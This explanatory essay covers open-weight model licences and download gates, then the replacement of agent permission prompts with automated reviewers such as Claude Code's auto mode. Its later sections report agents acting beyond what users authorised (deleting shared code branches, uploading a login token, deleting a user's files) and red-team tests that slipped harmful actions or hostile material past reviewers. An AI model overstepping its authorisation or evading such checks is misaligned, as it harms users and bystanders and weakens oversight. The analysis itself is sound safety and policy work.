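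Older releases were similar. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI published its gpt-oss models that August under Apache 2.0. Both licences allow almost any use, and neither company added a gate. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to a Hugging Face report described in TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

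Some licences have become more restrictive, mostly to protect revenue. Moonshot's July 2025 licence required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" in their products (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, goes further. A company that earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta, and everyone who uses the model in a product must display "Built with Muse" (Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

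Meta's licence also includes an acceptable use policy, the only one of these terms that could be aimed at preventing harm. The policy gives Meta grounds to sue a business that openly breaks it. But a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning to extort a hospital, and Lambert expects many users to ignore this one and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

Developers have put more effort into changing the models themselves. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it. Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That reduction is modest compared with the gain over the previous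 model, Kimi K3, which solved only 33.3%. But everyone who downloads the model gets the weaker version, even from a leaked or repackaged copy. Restoring the lost ability would take suitable data and computing power.

Moonshot made these cuts even though a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so competition didn't stop it from giving up some ability. Moonshot was also under pressure from the White House, which had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips.

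### Do gates reduce downloads?

Good measurements of how a gate affects downloads are hard to find, though the data for one exist. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, combined Hugging Face's complete download history up to August 2025 with information about each model, including access restrictions. A researcher could compare a model's weekly downloads before and after its developer added or removed a gate, much as Hill and Shaw studied wikis before and after they began to require accounts. Comparing gated models with ungated ones would be misleading, because famous developers may be more likely to use gates and their models would be popular anyway. The comparison would also have to account for documentation, since *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that documentation length and the number of code examples were among the best predictors of downloads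 across 66,909 models.

Longpre and colleagues' figures do show how common copies are. Among models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, the top source of downloads was LM Studio's community account, with 16.4% of the total. The account repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. A compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded models, but Meta's original wasn't. People mostly choose such copies because they are easier to run, but downloading one usually avoids the original's gate as well.

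The second most downloaded model on the list was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. It counted as new because other people re-uploaded it after Runway, the company that first published it, deleted its page in August 2024. So even when a publisher withdraws a model completely, its users may barely notice.

Downloads have also shifted from American to Chinese models. American developers have had 27.5% of downloads since 2020 and Chinese developers 6.3%, but for models uploaded in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% and American developers 15.8%. Most of the rest went to unaffiliated users and international groups. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) puts the Chinese share at 41% by August 2026, though part of that increase may come from a different way of counting.

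Download counts are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers, while automated software downloads some small models repeatedly. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1% (Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026)). National shares of downloads are therefore very weak evidence of who is downloading the most capable models.

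Gates and licences probably didn't cause much of the shift. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality, even though the Chinese ones are usually released first. He also thinks licences haven't determined which models people adopt. Chinese developers gained ground mainly because their models were better. Before Meta's and Reflection's October releases, he counted more than 20 Chinese models ahead of the best Western one.

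### Did competition remove the gates?

The dates in LLaMA's history don't fit well with the idea that competition weakened Meta's check on downloads. The model leaked in March 2023, when few open-weight models could compete with it, and the gate failed because people circumvented it. Meta then opened Llama 2 to the general public in July, two months before the French company Mistral released its first model. Meta kept its forms after strong rivals without gates appeared, and its staff were still refusing some people access to Llama 3.3 and SAM 3.

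Competition had a clearer effect on newer developers, which mostly didn't add gates. DeepSeek and Moonshot wanted programmers to try unfamiliar models, and a programmer who had to wait two days for approval could download another model in the meantime. Like the new garages in New York, these developers had few loyal customers.

The public may not have lost much protection, because the gates had never restricted access much. Even if every developer had copied Meta's form, a criminal would have needed only an email address, a repackaged copy or a torrent to get a model. Competition may have removed little more than a nuisance and a list of contacts.

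### Who decides whether to release?

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, it could still have decided to withhold the weights. After that, neither Moonshot nor any government could recall the model.

How competition affects this decision depends on how good a company's models are. A company with one of the best models can charge for access, so it has a reason to keep the weights private. One that is behind can use an open release to attract developers who would otherwise ignore it. Meta did both in the same month, releasing Muse Spark Open and keeping its stronger Muse Wonder models closed. According to Lambert, Reflection and Mistral had already announced their scores, but Meta published its weights first. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. In a race like this, if a company spends an extra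 month on safety tests, a better model may make its own irrelevant.

Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that such restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, 2026). The argument resembles the two-provider example, with countries in place of companies. Some signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Meta publishes open-weight models of its own. But Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, also opposed blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

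The American government has mostly accepted the argument. In August the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing models before release, which left out American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go to the government for voluntary tests, though officials might include open models later if their abilities jumped. The framework exempts the releases that nobody can undo, but open models have so far trailed closed ones, so testers would usually have already seen the same level of ability in a closed model.

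Officials also considered ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). As of mid-October, they had not added the developers of Chinese open models to the Entity List, a trade blacklist (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A ban would be hard to enforce against someone who already had a copy, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the models.

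### How long does an API check protect?

If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, an identity check can restrict access to it only until an open-weight model has it too. Raschka estimated this lag for general ability. For each major open model, he counted back from the day the weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
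|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months, and Hugging Face puts it at two to five months (ifeng's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026)).

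Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by early November Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher overall score. Anyone who wanted that general level of ability without Anthropic's filters had to wait less than five months.

The wait could be longer for a particular dangerous skill. Amazon (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, while the best closed model in the comparison scored 71.3%. But K3.1 Pro scored only 35.7% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 67.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. And some closed models are available only to approved customers or haven't been released at all, so Raschka's figures may understate the overall lead.

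Running the largest models also takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla reports that, on the index it uses, the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top. Most people would have to rent a large model from a hosting company, which could check its customers' identities. But any company with enough chips can host the same model, so a hosting company that checks identities has many more potential rivals than OpenAI does.

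Identity checks can also affect how far open models lag behind closed ones. If some open models improve by learning from closed models' answers, as Anthropic alleges, stopping that copying would give every other check more time to work. A delay of a few months can help if defenders use it to fix the flaws a new model can find, but it does little about a danger nobody knows how to fix.

### The case for open release

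Open weights let researchers study a model directly and repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. They also make users less dependent on a few companies. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A closed provider might never have found either group worth serving.

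Outsiders can also look for faults a developer has missed or would rather not discuss. Weights alone allow only part of this scrutiny, because researchers often can't see the training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

Open weights also help defenders. Stan reports that after American AI models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company's investigators used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. A security team that has the weights can keep sensitive records on its own computers and doesn't need a provider's approval. This would be particularly useful to the volunteer in a country that OpenAI's trusted-access programme doesn't serve.

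These benefits are strong reasons to release most models, including many that could cause some harm. They are weaker reasons to release a model whose main added risk is a catastrophe, because no one can recall the downloaded copies if scrutiny after the release reveals a danger.

### Managed access to biological models

Biological design tools are the best candidates for an exception. These models learn from protein or genetic sequences and can propose new ones. Most have little potential for harm, but one that could reliably redesign a virus to be more contagious or evade vaccines would be dangerous if misused. Few people have a legitimate use for such a model, and most of them work at institutions that can vouch for them, so a strict check would lose far fewer honest users than the same check on a general chatbot.

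LLaMA's history suggests that approved researchers shouldn't get the weights. A developer that offered the model only through an API could still review unusual requests and withdraw access. Researchers would lose some privacy and the freedom to modify the model, and those at small or poorly connected institutions might struggle to get approval.

Managed access also fails if somebody else publishes an equivalent. In November 2024 Google DeepMind offered the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, only to academics who applied for them. Within days, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anybody could download and use. No great harm followed, since DeepMind's restrictions seem to have been mainly about commercial use. But many biological models are much smaller than the leading language models, so a university group can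 often afford to build a substitute.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did for hacking. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, openly released Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. It had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from the training data. Someone with the right data and skills could try to train the model on those viruses.

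Public funders could make managed access more durable by requiring it for the few most hazardous models, much as the new American policy on DNA orders sets conditions for research grants. Such a rule would not cover privately funded or foreign developers. But someone who designs a dangerous sequence with one of their models still needs to have the DNA made, so screening by DNA suppliers could stop some people whom a check on the model had missed.

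## What has happened to permission prompts in AI agents?

Developers of AI agents are replacing many permission prompts with automated reviewers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to need users' approval before changing any file or running any command. Since August 2026, a second AI model has reviewed the riskier actions by default, and users rarely see a prompt. Anthropic's tests suggest that this model catches far more dangerous commands than people do, mainly because people approved nearly everything. Removing the prompts also made the product faster to use, so it is hard to tell how much competition contributed to the change.

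### What a user grants an agent

Suppose the owner of a small business wants an agent to deal with her suppliers' invoices. She first has to connect her email and accounting software, then set what the agent may do in each. In ChatGPT, the settings range from requiring her approval before the agent reads anything to allowing every action, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The standard menu for a whole account doesn't include "Allow all actions", so she would have to choose it for an individual app. Finally, the agent may ask her to approve a single action, such as sending an email. She can allow it once or, in some cases, choose "Always allow" and not see the question again.

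These steps are all onboarding friction because each one stands between the user and something the agent could do for her. Unlike an identity check, which keeps people out or records who they are, a permission prompt assumes that the user is honest and protects her from the agent's mistakes. She can therefore usually switch it off, which no bank lets its customers do with KYC.

An agent's mistakes can still hurt people other than its user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. At work, the person who clicks "approve" often wouldn't suffer the loss. For example, an employee tired of prompts may put the employer's database at risk.

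### How people answered the prompts

Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They approved only 61% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. Anthropic thinks the difference suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex.

That may be right, but a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If only one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, also approves about 99% of the requests it receives. People also reject plans for reasons other than danger, such as wanting a simpler design.

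The ways people avoided the prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses prompts, which Anthropic had labelled "dangerously skip permissions". 62% of users had either bypassed prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run programs, delete files or send data. Some of those clicks were probably sensible, since they may have silenced prompts only for a harmless command. But about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered any program in Python or a similar language. A short Python program can also delete files, so such a rule removes most of the protection.

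OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings permanently allowed a command that launches another copy of OpenAI's coding agent with its protections off.

These users circumvented the check without leaving for a rival.

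### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

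Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six commands that the classifier had let through, so having a tester review every command after the classifier would have raised the total only to 943.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may already have been faster clickers. Fatigue also explains less of the result than the decline suggests, because if everyone had stayed at 17%, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. Most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh, so shorter sessions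 or fewer prompts might not have helped much.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an early version for customers on its Team plan, and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). When Claude wants to do something in this mode, the system works through these steps:

1. It lets harmless actions, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. It also follows the user's own narrow rules but suspends very broad ones, like the rule allowing all Python programs.
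2. It lets Claude edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes and undo them.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks if in doubt.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the case more carefully and may reverse it.
5. If the action stays blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

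The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It checks whether the user authorised the particular action. For example, "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorise deleting copies of the code that colleagues share. The classifier has better information than Monzo's payment monitoring had, because it has the user's request, and it acts before the damage instead of afterwards.

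The fourth step saves users a lot of annoyance but reduces safety somewhat. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding careful reasoning cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of unauthorised actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic could have built a stricter reviewer but chose a more convenient one, which may still be the better choice if users would have switched off the stricter one.

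On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, except for people who had already set a different default. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the classifier's extra computing. In late October, it began extending the default to most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and for VS Code, a popular code editor. Users can still switch to Manual mode, which asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

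### Is auto mode safer than asking?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people believe that removing prompts is safe, so its evidence needs careful reading. The testers in its experiment worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose. A person guarding a company's customer records would probably pay more attention. But the difference is very large. Even if people caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would catch only about 54% of them.

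The experiment's results also don't include how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The 0.4% figure from Anthropic's early tests partly addresses this concern, but those tests used its employees' sessions and an earlier version of the classifier.

The 17% failure rate, which may be the more realistic estimate of what auto mode misses, comes from the same early tests. It is based on 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do more than an Anthropic employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. When the classifier missed one, it had usually recognised that the action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.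 In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

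Those percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manual approval and auto mode each led to 20 seriously harmful sessions. If the systems flagged 320 manual sessions and 830 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. The data also came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, which could affect the result.

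Users also chose their own mode at the time, and some chose manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to manual approval when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because the work in them is riskier.

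Anthropic paid outside companies for two further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile material could make an agent act against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automated reviewer.

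The second test's result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude without a reviewer, so the model itself provided nearly all of the protection. OpenAI's reviewer made a bigger difference, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, and OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

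Documented accidents show that agents can do damage, but they are less useful for comparing prompts with automated review. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misunderstanding an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee who reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. These accounts don't establish whether someone approved the harmful step or never saw a prompt.

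Anthropic also describes three accidents that auto mode prevented for its own staff. In one, Claude had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic picked these examples, and its article doesn't list any harmful actions that auto mode let through.

There is good evidence that auto mode is safer than skipping prompts, and fairly good evidence that it is safer than the way most people answer them. The evidence doesn't show that auto mode is safer than a careful reviewer. It also covers only Claude Code, whereas the October change reached other apps. Mistakes there can be harder to undo than a bad edit to a file, for example when a client has already read an email the agent sent.

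### What rival agents ask

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already interrupted people less than Claude Code originally did. It works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit files and run routine commands without asking. It asks before using the internet or reaching files outside the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, which sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user.

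Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. Auto-review instead approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so it asked the user only three times.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI hadn't made its reviewer, Auto-review, the default when it described its desktop app's permission settings in September. For most tasks, it recommended having the agent ask the user for approval, and people had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it. OpenAI also warns that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that Auto-review doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

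Personal agents, which shop, send messages and manage accounts, combine automated checks with a few prompts. In Meta's Muse, a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or asks the user. Meta executives told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve requests reflexively. Muse therefore carries out lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised but asks before sending email or buying something, according to Gear Live (2026).

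OpenAI's Dots work similarly. Users choose what their dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act. Buying something takes more effort, because the user reviews the seller, items, total and card and then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's release notes. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and added a screen for watching, stopping or redirecting the dots' work.

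Mistral AI's open-source agent, Vibe, prompts the user before acting outside its working folder or opening certain settings files that often contain passwords. Users can approve everything in advance with one option. Since the code is open, they could also remove the prompts from their own copy.

| Agent | When the user normally has to approve | How to get fewer questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | Rarely, mostly after repeated blocks | Bypass mode |
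| **Codex** (September 2026) | Before it goes online or leaves its workspace | Auto-review or Full Access, once enabled |
| **Dots** | Every purchase, and other actions depending on the user's choices | Let the dot do more on its own |
| **Muse** | Sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying | Give permission for a task, service or period |
| **Vibe** | Before it acts outside its folder or opens password files | Automatic approval |

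Agents that businesses build for their own staff can be more cautious. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, a person must by default approve any action that changes something, though the agent's builder can alter this. The buyer is an employer with data to protect, and may accept some inconvenience to its employees for the sake of safety.

### The prompts in Windows Vista

Microsoft had a similar problem with Windows Vista, which it released to consumers in January 2007. Its User Account Control feature asked users for confirmation when a program needed an administrator's powers and before many ordinary changes to settings. People complained about the prompts, some turned them off, and Apple made fun of the prompts in a television advert.

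Windows 7 kept the feature in 2009 but asked less often. By default, it no longer interrupted people who were changing Windows settings themselves, and a slider let them choose among four levels, from always asking to never. Software makers had also changed many programs to run without administrator powers, which made some prompts unnecessary. Codex's sandbox similarly reduces the need for prompts by limiting what a routine command can damage.

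Microsoft achieved part of the reduction by automatically trusting some of its own programs. Security researchers soon showed that malicious software could exploit that trust. Auto mode also exempts some actions, but it checks most of the risky ones individually, so it is a closer substitute for the prompt it replaced.

Windows ran on roughly nine out of ten personal computers at the time. Microsoft therefore had much less to fear from rivals than an AI company does, and it still cut back its prompts. Apple's advert shows that there was some competition, but users' annoyance may be enough to cause such a change.

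### Fatigue, better automation or competition?

Inattention, including fatigue, explains why the old prompts weren't very useful. But it had probably been a problem for as long as Claude Code had asked about every command, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced the prompts in 2026. To replace them, the company needed a model that could judge an action quickly, cheaply and with few false alarms.

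Before Anthropic released auto mode, some customers were already trying to build their own version. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, made a tool that sent each proposed action to a small AI model. The tool approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. Vorwerck reports that Nuro's engineers hated the permission prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. Zhou dropped his project when auto mode came out.

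Auto mode is commercially attractive. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent also works nine times as long between interruptions. If 25% more pull requests meant 25% more useful work, an employer who spends $10,000 a month on a programmer would gain $2,500 a month, far more than a typical subscription costs. Even a tenth of that gain could persuade an employer to switch to a rival that offered it.

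The true effect of auto mode is probably smaller. People who chose it may already have been the most productive users, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. Customers could also get the same speed without leaving Claude Code by bypassing its prompts, so Anthropic may have been losing safety more than customers.

The timing fits competition but doesn't prove it. OpenAI released Auto-review about a month after Anthropic introduced auto mode, and both Muse and Dots arrived in September with separate checks. The companies may have copied one another, or responded independently to the same complaints once their models were good enough. None of them has said it removed prompts because of a rival. A sharp fall in signups after a competitor reduced its prompts would be better evidence.

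Competition may even have improved the replacement for permission prompts. Anthropic, presumably expecting customers to care about security, published a comparison in which its agent resisted attacks better than OpenAI's. The buyer of a coding agent can lose their own files if the agent makes a mistake, so permission prompts are more like multi-factor authentication than like know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

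That incentive works only if buyers can tell a careful reviewer from a lax one. Otherwise a company could loosen its reviewer a little each time customers complained, and its product would seem faster but no less safe. Outside tests like those by Apollo and Trajectory Labs could help buyers tell the difference, especially if someone other than the seller commissioned them and repeated them after each update.

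Some prompts have survived. Dots and Muse ask before a purchase, which happens rarely and has an obvious cost, so the user has reason to read the question. Zhou still reviews what Claude writes to other teams before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him. Anthropic chose these customers for its article, but their caution suggests that people will tolerate a prompt when a mistake would embarrass them in front of others.

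Users have less reason to keep a prompt when the agent is doing what they want at someone else's expense. Axios reports that other services are preparing for large numbers of agents that persistently try to get tickets or reservations for their owners. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use such agents. A permission prompt wouldn't help Resy, because the user would approve the booking.
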